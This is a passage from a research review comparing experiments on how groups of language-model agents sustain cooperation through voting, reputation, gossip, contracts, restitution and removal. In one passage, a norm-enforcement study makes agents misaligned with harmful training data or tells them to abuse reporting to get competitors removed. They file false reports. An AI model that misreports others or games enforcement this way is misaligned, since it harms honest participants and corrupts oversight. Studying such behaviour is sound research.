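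DeepSeek-R1's results complicate Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models cooperate less. In their public goods game, an agent gains by free-riding no matter how well it understands the game. But in the fishery, a better understanding can keep even a selfish agent from ruining the lake it depends on.

In the harsh setting, groups using the three larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer when they started out altruistic. Groups using the smaller models overfished early and collapsed regardless of their starting strategies. Llama-3.3-70B was the only model whose survival time differed reliably from the others'. Model choice accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time in the rich setting and 6 percent in the harsh one. Differences in judgment may matter less when the fish stock grows back so slowly that most groups fail early.

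### Removing the vote and the learning

To find out what kept groups alive, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote on a shared policy, the ability to learn from richer peers, or both, in runs with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

| What agents could do | Average survival, in rounds |
|---|---|
| Learn from peers and vote | about 23 (calculated) |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Learn from peers only | 17.6 |
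| Neither | 16.2 |

Gupta and colleagues don't report the average for the full design, but it can be calculated from their other figures. They compare the groups that could only learn, and those that could do neither, with an average of 20.98 rounds. The sample sizes in these two tests show that this average covers all 720 runs, 180 in each of the four conditions. For the four conditions to average 20.98, the full design must have averaged about 23.0 rounds.

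Groups with both voting and learning lasted about seven rounds longer than groups with neither, and groups with voting alone lasted longer still. Learning without a vote added little more than one round. Gupta and colleagues explain that without a shared policy, agents imitate whoever is doing well in the short term, which in a fishery can easily be the agent that is overfishing. They add that learning can work when agents start out altruistic.

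Voting alone worked best among selfish starters, whose groups lasted 38.2 rounds on average. The average for all groups with voting alone was 27.1 rounds, so the remaining groups must have averaged about 21.5. Gupta and colleagues take the result for selfish starters as a sign that voting alone can outperform the full design, but they compare it with the 27.1-round average for voting alone and publish no average for selfish starters under the full design. Their explanation is that learning makes selfish groups less stable. Selfish starters may also have done well because they caught enough to avoid starving while the vote kept them from taking too much.

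The benefit of voting depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups survived 16.7 rounds on average, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B groups averaged 32.3. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a shared policy is enough for models that reason before answering, while others also need to learn from their peers. But GPT-4o was the only model in this comparison that doesn't reason before answering, so the difference could just as well be specific to GPT-4o.

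It is also unclear whether the vote itself mattered. Agents in the voting conditions regularly had to write down what everyone should do, and then saw a policy in every prompt. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, found that a much weaker intervention can change behaviour. In their 20-round public goods game, they privately asked each agent after every round which contribution was typical and which was socially acceptable, and included its answers in later prompts. This raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10 in all four of the small models they tested. Allowing the agents to discuss their contributions did not reliably raise them further. Isolating the effect of voting in the fishery would require a condition in which agents receive a policy that nobody has voted on.

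Agreement on a norm was not enough to keep a group alive. At the end of each run, Gupta and colleagues measured how similar the agents' personal norms were to each other and to the group's average. Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored very high on both measures but typically survived only about 30 rounds in the rich setting. Muralidharan and colleagues caution that similar behaviour does not necessarily mean agents share a norm, since they may also contribute alike because they imitate each other or expect better treatment in return. Their agents agreed more closely on what others typically contributed than on what they ought to contribute.

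### Switching punishment off

The experiment's direct evidence on punishment comes from the rule-based agents. Gupta and colleagues ran simulations of these agents with a fine of 10 or 14 fish, and in some they disabled punishment after 15 rounds. Cooperation then declined rapidly, and the lake emptied faster than in simulations where punishment continued.

This result helps check that the simulation works as intended, but the formulas make it almost inevitable. Rule-based agents copy whoever has the higher payoff, and without fines the heaviest fishers have the highest payoffs until the lake's fish run low. The result doesn't depend on how an agent interprets a fine, or on whether it would keep following a norm after enforcement stops.

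In a wider set of simulations, with 100 runs for each combination of fine and growth rate, stronger punishment generally prolonged survival when the growth rate was between 0.25 and 0.75. The harsh setting's growth rate of 0.2 is just below that range. A higher fine can discourage overfishing, but it can't make the fish grow back faster, and it brings a punished agent closer to starvation.

Gupta and colleagues also compared altruistic and selfish groups of rule-based agents. The altruistic groups survived longer in the harsh setting, and mixed groups did best in the rich one. But the altruistic agents were programmed to punish violations with a probability of at most 10 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent for the selfish agents, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of restraint in fishing from the effect of punishment.

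Every language-model group could punish throughout the game, including the groups with neither learning nor voting, whose result was 16.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues write in their introduction that punishment and social learning can lead to cooperation across different language models, but their experiments did not compare these models with and without punishment, so they don't support the claim about punishment.

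The result for rule-based agents cannot replace the missing test, because punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine language models that Bin Tareaf could compare. For eight of the 11 models in that experiment, first-round contributions were close to those of people, but groups then developed differently. Bin Tareaf therefore considers such simulations useful for forming hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but not for predicting how it develops or estimating the effect of an institution such as punishment.

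It is also unclear whether punishment fades over the 50 rounds, because neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often the language models fined each other or whether the rate changed during a run. Neither reports who punished whom, so readers cannot tell whether the fines went to overfishers or whether punished agents retaliated. If the fee was 0 for the language models too, even a steady rate of punishment would not show that they were willing to pay to punish.

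### Whether graduated sanctions arise unprompted

Gupta and colleagues based their design on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had long managed shared resources successfully. In 1990 she published principles that such communities tend to follow, including monitoring, a say for members in the rules, and graduated sanctions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines graduated sanctions as penalties proportionate to the seriousness and context of an offence, imposed by other users of the resource or by accountable officials. The fishery has the first two, but its fine does not change with the number of previous offences or the number of fish taken over the limit.

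Tuoti (2026), in *MASTOC-LLM*, asks whether language models develop monitoring and graduated sanctions on their own. Three agents keep cows on a shared pasture. Each round, an agent receives a prompt describing the pasture's state, its own herd size and what the others have done. It then adds a cow, removes one or leaves its herd unchanged, and gives a reason. The experimenter can also let agents remember recent rounds and send each other short messages. An older version of the simulation, by Julia Schindler, used rule-based herders that calculated the best response to the others.

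In preliminary experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Tuoti found four recurring patterns of collapse, called cooperative paralysis, defection cascade, overshoot-panic and hybrid architecture failure. Their timing depended on how much the agents remembered, whether they could communicate and the model's post-training. The published description doesn't define the patterns or give the number of runs, their length or how often each pattern occurred. It also doesn't report whether any group developed graduated sanctions before collapsing.

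The herders had few ways to develop graduated sanctions. The only actions in *MASTOC-LLM* are adding, removing or keeping a cow and, if the experimenter allows it, sending a message. A herder can scold or threaten an overgrazer by message but cannot fine it. It could retaliate by adding a cow, but this would damage the pasture for all three herders, including the one that had shown restraint. Without a memory of earlier rounds, it would also have trouble punishing a repeat offender more severely than a first-time one. Collapse under these rules is therefore weak evidence that language models would not use graduated sanctions if they could.

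Agents that are free to write their own rules propose penalties, but not ones that they would have to pay to impose. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents deliberated about rules in three environments, with ten runs in each. One environment was a public goods game in which an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another. Many of the proposed rules mentioned penalties, but in all 30 runs the agents left enforcement to the simulation software or an overseer. None proposed that agents should pay to punish each other, although such rules did emerge when the researchers replaced deliberation with an evolutionary process. In the fishery, DeepSeek-R1's example policy for round 50 likewise requires a strict range of effort "with penalties", but doesn't specify their size or who should impose them.

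## Reputation as the sanction

With a reputation record, nobody has to pay to punish, because later partners can penalise a defector by refusing to help. The simplest setting for this is the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Suppose c is 1 unit and b is 3. A donor who refuses to help a known defector saves 1 unit and deprives the defector of 3. A standard punishment point also takes 3 units from its target, but the punisher pays 1 unit to use it.

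Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, work out when the threat of refusal is enough to make a selfish player help. In their version, players alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice. Suppose that one refusal costs a player all future help. A player who always helps then earns −c, b, −c, b and so on, while a player who refuses earns nothing from then on. If a unit in the next round is worth γ units now, because the player is impatient or the game may end first, always helping is worth

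(γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

Helping is therefore worthwhile when γ is at least c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the next round has to count for at least a third as much as the present one. If the players know which round is last, this threat fails by backward induction, as does the threat of fines.

### Refusing a defector without looking like one

Refusing to help someone has a downside for the refuser if it damages the refuser's own reputation. Suppose Ben has refused to help someone who deserved help. Ann must now decide whether to help Ben, and Cleo will later decide whether to help Ann.

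| Ann's earnings | If Ann helps Ben | If Ann refuses Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo knows only whether Ann helped | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Cleo also knows that Ben is a defector | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

If Cleo knows only what Ann did, Ann earns 2 units more by helping Ben, so his refusal goes unpunished. Punishing him would again leave Ann worse off, because she would lose help from others. Players who help everyone, including defectors, keep their good reputation and become second-order free-riders.

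The top row is image scoring, a rule that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998. Helping gives a player a good reputation and refusing gives a bad one, whoever the recipient is. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that image scoring cannot distinguish a refusal that punishes a bad player from one that exploits a good player.

Second-order rules solve Ann's problem by judging an act partly by the recipient's reputation, as *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) explains. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa also let the judgement depend on the donor's own reputation. There are then eight situations to judge as good or bad and four in which a donor must decide whether to help, which gives 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 combinations. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Ohtsuki and Iwasa derived the "leading eight", eight norms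 that can maintain cooperation, in papers of 2004 and 2006. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that all eight do so when γ exceeds c/b, provided that players almost always know each other's reputations.

To apply that proviso when judging Ann, Cleo has to know that Ben was a defector, which requires knowing whom Ben refused and whether that person deserved help. A first-order record lists only what a player did, while a higher-order record also covers the conduct of the player's partners, and perhaps of their partners. The higher-order record makes the prompt longer and gives a language model more opportunities to misread it.

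### Ratings, gossip and broken ties

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), leave all judgements of reputation to the agents. In their system, RepuNet, 20 agents start with no ties to one another. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words and grades it. The prompt lists the partner's trustworthiness, competence and inclination to help and cooperate as things to consider. The agent also describes its own reputation, then decides whether to keep the partner for future rounds.

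Next, the agent decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom. The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip turned out not to be credible. The listener then updates its opinion of the absent agent and may cut an existing tie with it. It cannot form a tie with an agent it has never met.

Ren and colleagues used three scenarios:

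- In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing.
- In an energy-saving programme, taking part is inconvenient but helps the community. Agents can change their decision after every five rounds of conversation.
- In an investment game, a trustee promises an investor a share of the returns. The investment doubles, and the trustee then keeps the promise or breaks it.

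All three used GPT-4o mini, with five runs each. Ren and colleagues ended a run once cooperation had stabilised, so the number of rounds varied and any later decline would have been missed. Each run lasted at least ten rounds, since one of their analyses averages over the last ten.

| Cooperation in the last five rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
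| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs. Removing the ratings lowered it by 47 to 72 points. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20 percent without ratings, but in their figures this happened only when they removed gossip as well. They did not test ratings with randomly assigned partners, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the choice of partners.

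The gossip may have had little effect because so little of it was critical. In the energy scenario, about 90 percent of it was positive, and the most gossiped-about agents had the best reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who are more willing to pass on bad news. Defectors still lost partners, mostly because agents that had dealt with them directly cut ties. In the published snapshots, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters, and those with bad reputations were on the edge.

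The agents' instructions also helped, because they described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and the other ten as self-interested. With RepuNet, 85 percent participation in the energy programme means that 17 agents joined on average, including at least seven of the self-interested ones. Without RepuNet, fewer than four joined, so most of the altruistic agents stayed out too, although they were described as putting the community before their own comfort. Selfish instructions alone therefore cannot explain why cooperation collapsed.

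It is less certain that fear of losing partners explains why cooperation survived. The rating prompt repeatedly reminds agents that a good reputation requires helping and cooperating. RepuNet's questions could raise cooperation by themselves, as Muralidharan and colleagues' private questions about norms did. A suitable control would have agents write ratings that no one else sees and that don't affect the choice of partners.

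RepuNet also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with models other than GPT-4o mini, from 10 to 95 percent with Qwen3 plus and from 25 to 95 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Six agents, four games and a choice of mechanisms

*CoopEval* gives reputation a much less favourable result. This benchmark compares several mechanisms that, in theory, allow selfish players to cooperate. Its six agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They play four games:

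- a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector takes 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing
- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5
- a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest more while the other decides whether to share the returns
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower one earns that number plus 2 and the other earns it minus 2, so each gains by undercutting the other until both name 2.

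The prompts tell every agent to maximise its own total points and give the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1. In the baseline condition, where agents play each game once, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated in about half of its games, but it still free-rode about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game. The contrast seen in early 2025 between reasoning models and others has largely disappeared here, because the others now defect as well.

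Under repetition, agents play the same partner every round, while under reputation they get a new random partner each round and see a record of that partner's conduct. The simple record lists the partner's own recent games, and the fuller one also includes earlier games of the agents the partner played, and so on. Both cover the last three rounds. According to the prompt, each round has an 80 percent chance of leading to another, which makes five rounds on average. But the software always ran 15 rounds and gave each one 80 percent of the weight of the round before, so the first five rounds determine at least two-thirds of the score.

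### Why each mechanism could work

The proof that repetition can sustain cooperation uses a grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 in every later round. With an 80 percent chance of continuing, the expected number of later rounds is

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4,

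so the player gives up 4 points to gain 1.

This conclusion holds even though the agents see little of the past. If the others retaliate for only three rounds, the expected loss is still 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points. The margin is smallest for the second player in the trust game, who gains 10 points by keeping the returns and then loses 6 per round, for an expected loss of about 11.7 over three rounds.

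The same threat works with changing partners if they can see the record, but Ann's problem returns. With the simple record, nobody gains by defecting first, as long as everyone believes that the others will punish. But a player who has to punish a defector may prefer not to, because refusing to cooperate will look bad to the next partner. *CoopEval* therefore uses a rule called standing for the fuller record, under which a player becomes bad only by failing to cooperate with a good partner. The strict form of the proof requires an unlimited record, not three rounds.

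The remaining two mechanisms don't depend on later rounds. A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it. If it cooperates only when everyone has delegated and defects otherwise, a player who stays out gets universal defection instead of universal cooperation. Every agent proposes a mediator, and the agents vote on which one to use.

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose a defector in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the other player 2 points. Defecting then earns 1 point whatever the other player does, while cooperating earns 2, so cooperation is the selfish choice. Agents again propose contracts and vote on them, and the winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs it. Unlike an ordinary fine, the payments don't destroy points, because they go to other players.

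### How much each mechanism achieved

In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The averages come from *CoopEval*, and the scores for each game are its published payoffs rescaled in the same way.

| | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Traveller's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
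| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Reputation helped considerably in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, but barely in the public goods game and not at all in the traveller's dilemma. Contracts worked about equally well in all four. Under a contract, an agent only has to compare two payoffs, whereas under reputation it has to guess how strangers will interpret its record.

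Agents did worse with the fuller record in every game, although it should have helped them recognise justified refusals. *CoopEval* suggests that models handle long histories badly, and notes that people also tend to judge others by simple first-order rules. But when the researchers varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, agents did better with the fuller record in two of the five settings.

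In the same tests, with the simple record, the score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent. This contradicts the theory, in which a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The agents' cooperation apparently did not come from calculating what their reputation would earn them later.

### Defectors punished, cooperators unrewarded

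The models did use the record to punish, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet, even though reputation can support cooperation only if a good record is rewarded.

Partners lack a history only in the first round, so the comparison also compares early play with later play. By round six, an agent may have lost points to several defectors and have defections in its own record, which give its partner a reason to defect. Its reluctance could therefore reflect the general decline in cooperation rather than distrust of cooperators.

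The agents' explanations support both readings. GPT-5.2 sorted the explanations into categories and found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of those given under reputation, and almost no mention of repaying good or bad treatment. Under repetition, agents did mention repayment, mostly Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut between 50 and 100 percent of the time. The Gemini versions cooperated more at first but earned the least under both kinds of record. In the public goods game with the fuller record, they earned slightly less than they would have if everyone had always defected. Qwen3-30B, one of the models that cooperated less at first, earned the most.

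### What changes when users switch models

An equal mix of six agents is unlikely to last if users can see which ones earn more. *CoopEval* simulates users switching between agents with replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. All six agents start with equal shares, and the simulation runs for 1,000 steps. At each step, the software multiplies an agent's share by e^(0.1u), where u is its average payoff against the current mix, and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If one agent earns one point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5 percent per step.

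| | Equal mix | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, switching eliminated the little cooperation there was, because agents that sometimes cooperated earned less. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, switching increased cooperation. Models that defected or misjudged the mechanism lost users, and those that remained cooperated with each other almost completely. Switching helped most under repetition, even though repetition has no outside enforcement.

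The simulation reuses the results of games already played, so the models' shares of the population change but their behavior doesn't. It also can't add a new model that exploits the survivors. The near-perfect scores therefore show that some of these six agents cooperate fully with each other, but not that the mechanisms would withstand a determined free-rider.

The table omits reputation because replicator dynamics require a payoff for each combination of models, and under reputation an agent's payoff depends on a series of partners. Gemini's low earnings suggest that switching might have favoured less cooperative models under reputation. But early earnings don't always predict later success. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started in second place and finished second to last as the mix of models changed.

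### Gossip among selfish strangers

Without reputation, agents in RepuNet and *CoopEval* cooperated at nearly the same rate in the prisoner's dilemma, 9 and 10 percent. (With the payoffs in *CoopEval*, the score in this game equals the share of cooperative choices.) With reputation, cooperation reached 93 percent in RepuNet, but at most 41 percent in *CoopEval*'s main experiment and 54 percent when the researchers varied the settings. The experiments differ in their instructions, how agents meet and what the record contains. The work of Zhu and colleagues helps narrow down the cause, because their agents have selfish instructions and random partners, as in *CoopEval*, but gossip in words, as in RepuNet.

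In the donation game, only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient must then post a message about it to a permanent log that everyone can read, using one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism). The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and the game as endless. In the runs with full cooperation, each agent helped four times. Since agents alternate between the roles, the software must have stopped after eight rounds.

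| Donors who helped | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight cases. When the prompt instead announced a fixed number of rounds, the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly did not help, even with gossip, while some of the others kept helping. The reasoning models also cooperated more when the prompt gave future rounds more weight. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these models respond more closely to incentives and are not less cooperative by nature. The DeepSeek-V3.1 results suggest some caution, since turning the model's reasoning on or off made little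 difference in the endless game.

Zhu and colleagues found that agents based on reasoning models mostly criticised donors who refused, unlike the agents in RepuNet. Agents based on other models tended to comment neutrally. When the team added an agent that never helped, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents compared this gossip with their own experience and so still earned more than the two liars.

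When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompt explained which was good. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with messages. One possible reason is that a single digit can't show that the recipient of a refusal deserved it.

The theory in the same paper has this problem. In its proof that gossip can sustain cooperation, donors refuse to help anyone reported for refusing, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. A donor who punishes a defector is therefore reported too and loses all future help, so the donor would do better to help the defector. The proof doesn't cover this case. The standing rule in *CoopEval* avoids the problem by excusing refusals to help bad players.

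How far gossip travels also matters. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) compares opinions that agents keep to themselves, share with neighbours or broadcast to everyone. Its agents are simpler programs than language models and learn by trial and error. The reach of gossip affected cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and in a harvesting game, where sharing opinions also led to more sustainable harvests. However, Wu and Silva make each agent's reputation part of its reward, so the agents have a reason to protect their reputations even if nobody ever refuses to help them.

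### Why reputation worked in one experiment and not the other

Selfish agents cooperated at high rates in Zhu and colleagues' game, which shows that reputation can work without altruists. RepuNet's ten altruistic agents may still have helped by giving the others someone to cooperate with at the start. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, many agents defected before anyone had a record, and a few defectors can spoil many agents' records when everyone keeps changing partners.

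Choosing partners isn't necessary either, since Zhu and colleagues paired their agents at random, but it offers a way around Ann's problem. An agent in RepuNet can punish a defector by cutting the tie, which nobody will mistake for a defection. An agent in *CoopEval* has to play whoever comes next. If it defects against a defector, the simple record shows its next partner only the defection.

The content of the record is the most likely remaining explanation. Agents in RepuNet and in Zhu and colleagues' game read judgements in plain language, such as praise for a generous donor. In *CoopEval*, they read that Agent #9 played A0 and received 0 points, and must infer what kind of player Agent #9 is. The greater weight that Zhu and colleagues put on future rounds (0.99 instead of 0.8) is a less likely explanation, because raising the chance of another round did not increase cooperation in *CoopEval*.

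Two other differences could matter. Zhu and colleagues used the same model for every agent in a group, while *CoopEval* mixed different models. They also kept a permanent log, while the record in *CoopEval* went back only three rounds. An experimenter could test the effect of plain-language judgements by letting each agent in *CoopEval* add one sentence about its partner to the record and changing nothing else.

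## Penalties imposed by a vote or a central enforcer

A bad reputation harms an agent only when others next decide how to treat it. That can be too late in a shared fishery, where one agent may destroy the stock within a few rounds. A majority vote or a central enforcer can penalise the offence directly.

### Putting the fish back

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests voted penalties in a common-pool fishery. When the group included one adversarial agent, such as a greedy outsider, the stock fell to zero within two to three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent this. In a second condition, agents could sanction a member by majority vote, and the software immediately returned that member's catch to the lake. This improved the outcome by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families (eight random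 seeds, p < 0.015). Ejecting the outsider or delaying the return worked less well.

The abstract omits the outcome measure, the number of rounds and how the agents voted. If the measure is survival time, groups with the vote lasted somewhere between 5 and 13 rounds. A time limit like GovSim's 12 months may have cut off the most successful runs.

GovSim's rules may explain why timing matters so much. Suppose the lake holds 100 tons, four villagers take 10 tons each and the outsider takes 50. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the 10 tons left become 20.

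| Response to the outsider | Tons left to reproduce | Tons at the start of the second month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Ejection | 10 | 20 |
| Its catch returns after the fish have reproduced | 10 | 70 |
| Its catch returns immediately | 60 | 100 |

Ejection prevents the next offence but doesn't replace the fish already lost. The four remaining villagers would have to stop fishing for three months for the lake to refill. If they delay ejecting the outsider and it takes the remaining fish in the second month, ejection is useless, while restitution can still recover its latest catch. Ejection should work better than restitution against an offender that takes a little too much every month, because the group votes only once instead of after every offence.

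A majority could also misuse the vote by confiscating the catch of someone who has fished responsibly. If the lake is full and everyone fishes at the safe level, the others gain nothing from this, since the stock returns to 100 tons anyway. But if the lake holds only 60 tons, returning a safe catch of 6 tons adds 12 tons to the next month's stock. Without a voting record, readers cannot tell whether groups did this.

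Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. The paper concludes that formal enforcement works because it doesn't rely on anyone's social responsiveness. That is plausible, since the software moves the fish whether or not the outsider listens. But whether talk succeeds also depends on the listener, and if the outsider ran on the same model as the villagers, the Claude groups may have faced an outsider that was easier to persuade.

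### Reports, a judge and permanent removal

A vote is less useful when many of the voters are offenders. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested groups in which half of the agents were bad. In their fishing game, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each agent can catch at most 100 per round. The game lasts 15 rounds, and the first is only for talking. Agents see each other's catches and receive guidelines that require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

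Any agent can report another and give a reason. The penalty is permanent removal, after which an agent earns nothing. Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling the reports:

- Naive: every report removes its target.
- Checked: a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the guidelines, the report and the target's last three rounds of actions. The software removes the target only if this judge finds a clear violation.
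- Backfire: the same check, but a rejected report removes the reporter.
- RepVote: each agent has a reliability score, and the judge examines a target only when the scores of those reporting it add up to at least 2/3.
- EscRepVote: the same, but each further false report lowers the score more heavily.

Under EscRepVote, an agent with v valid and f false reports has a reliability of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

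A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, so its report is enough to trigger a check. One false report reduces its score to 1/3, and a second reduces it to 1/6. It then needs 18 valid reports to return to 2/3, compared with six after one false report. RepVote counts each false report only once, so an agent can keep its influence indefinitely by filing two valid reports for every false one.

All the agents used versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to fishing. They told other agents to win at all costs, and gave some of these a hint or an explicit instruction to eliminate competitors by reporting them. The table gives the results for the fishery. A score of 1 means the mechanism separated violators from compliant agents no better than random removal, and higher scores are better.

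| | Trained on bad data | Told to win | Hint to abuse reports | Told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

The agents trained on bad data mostly filed accurate reports in the fishery, so even the naive rule worked. In two other environments, where agents competed for customers, the same kind of agent filed many false reports, and the naive rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. A seller benefits from the removal of any competitor, whereas a fisher has a particular reason to report whoever is depleting the lake. Agents told to win at all costs did not single out those depleting the lake. Under the naive rule, they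 reported so many others that the fishery ended within three rounds.

EscRepVote was the most dependable mechanism, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. But in the fishery, it needed more checking than the plain Checked rule in three of the four cases. The scores also depend on GPT-5 mini, which judged afterwards who had broken the guidelines. It missed 81 of the 335 fishers that GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, classified as violators.

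These results show who was removed, but not whether the threat of removal made anyone fish less or whether more fish survived. The catch limit makes removal more promising here than in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, because one agent can take only about 3 percent of a full lake before anyone reports it. Four agents that always caught the maximum would need 13 rounds of fishing to empty the lake, although 20 would need only two.

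### Deterrence and containment

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent expects it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write the condition as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is what an agent gains by offending, p is the probability of a penalty and S is what the penalty costs. The outsider in the GovSim example gains 40 tons by taking 50 instead of 10, and loses all 50 if the vote goes against it. A selfish outsider is therefore better off fishing responsibly only if it expects at least an 80 percent chance of losing the vote.

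Restitution protects the lake even when this condition fails, because every successful vote puts 50 tons back whether or not the outsider foresaw it or will behave differently next time. Removal also limits the harm an agent can do, even if the agent does not change its mind. A fine that destroys an offender's savings neither restores the lake nor restrains the offender, so it helps the group only if it changes someone's later behaviour.

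The distinction matters for language models because an agent sanctioned in one round may be unaware of the sanction in the next. Johnson (2026) makes this point in *Deliberative Curation*, a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, and concludes that software must enforce sanctions by limiting access rather than count on the agent to learn. Teo's Qwen agents had a similar problem because the published prompts included no record of past fines. An experimenter can fix this by adding the penalty to later prompts, but someone running an open platform may not control what other people's agents remember.

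In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) included offenders that no penalty could deter. In their market, 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods and must trade for the other two. An agent can cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen added four simple programs that always cheat after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The market ran for 200 rounds, much longer than Gupta and colleagues' fishery, and is apparently the longest experiment in which language models could fine each other.

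| Average earnings per honest agent | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheating programs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Judge | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer punishment | 189 | 160 | 685 |

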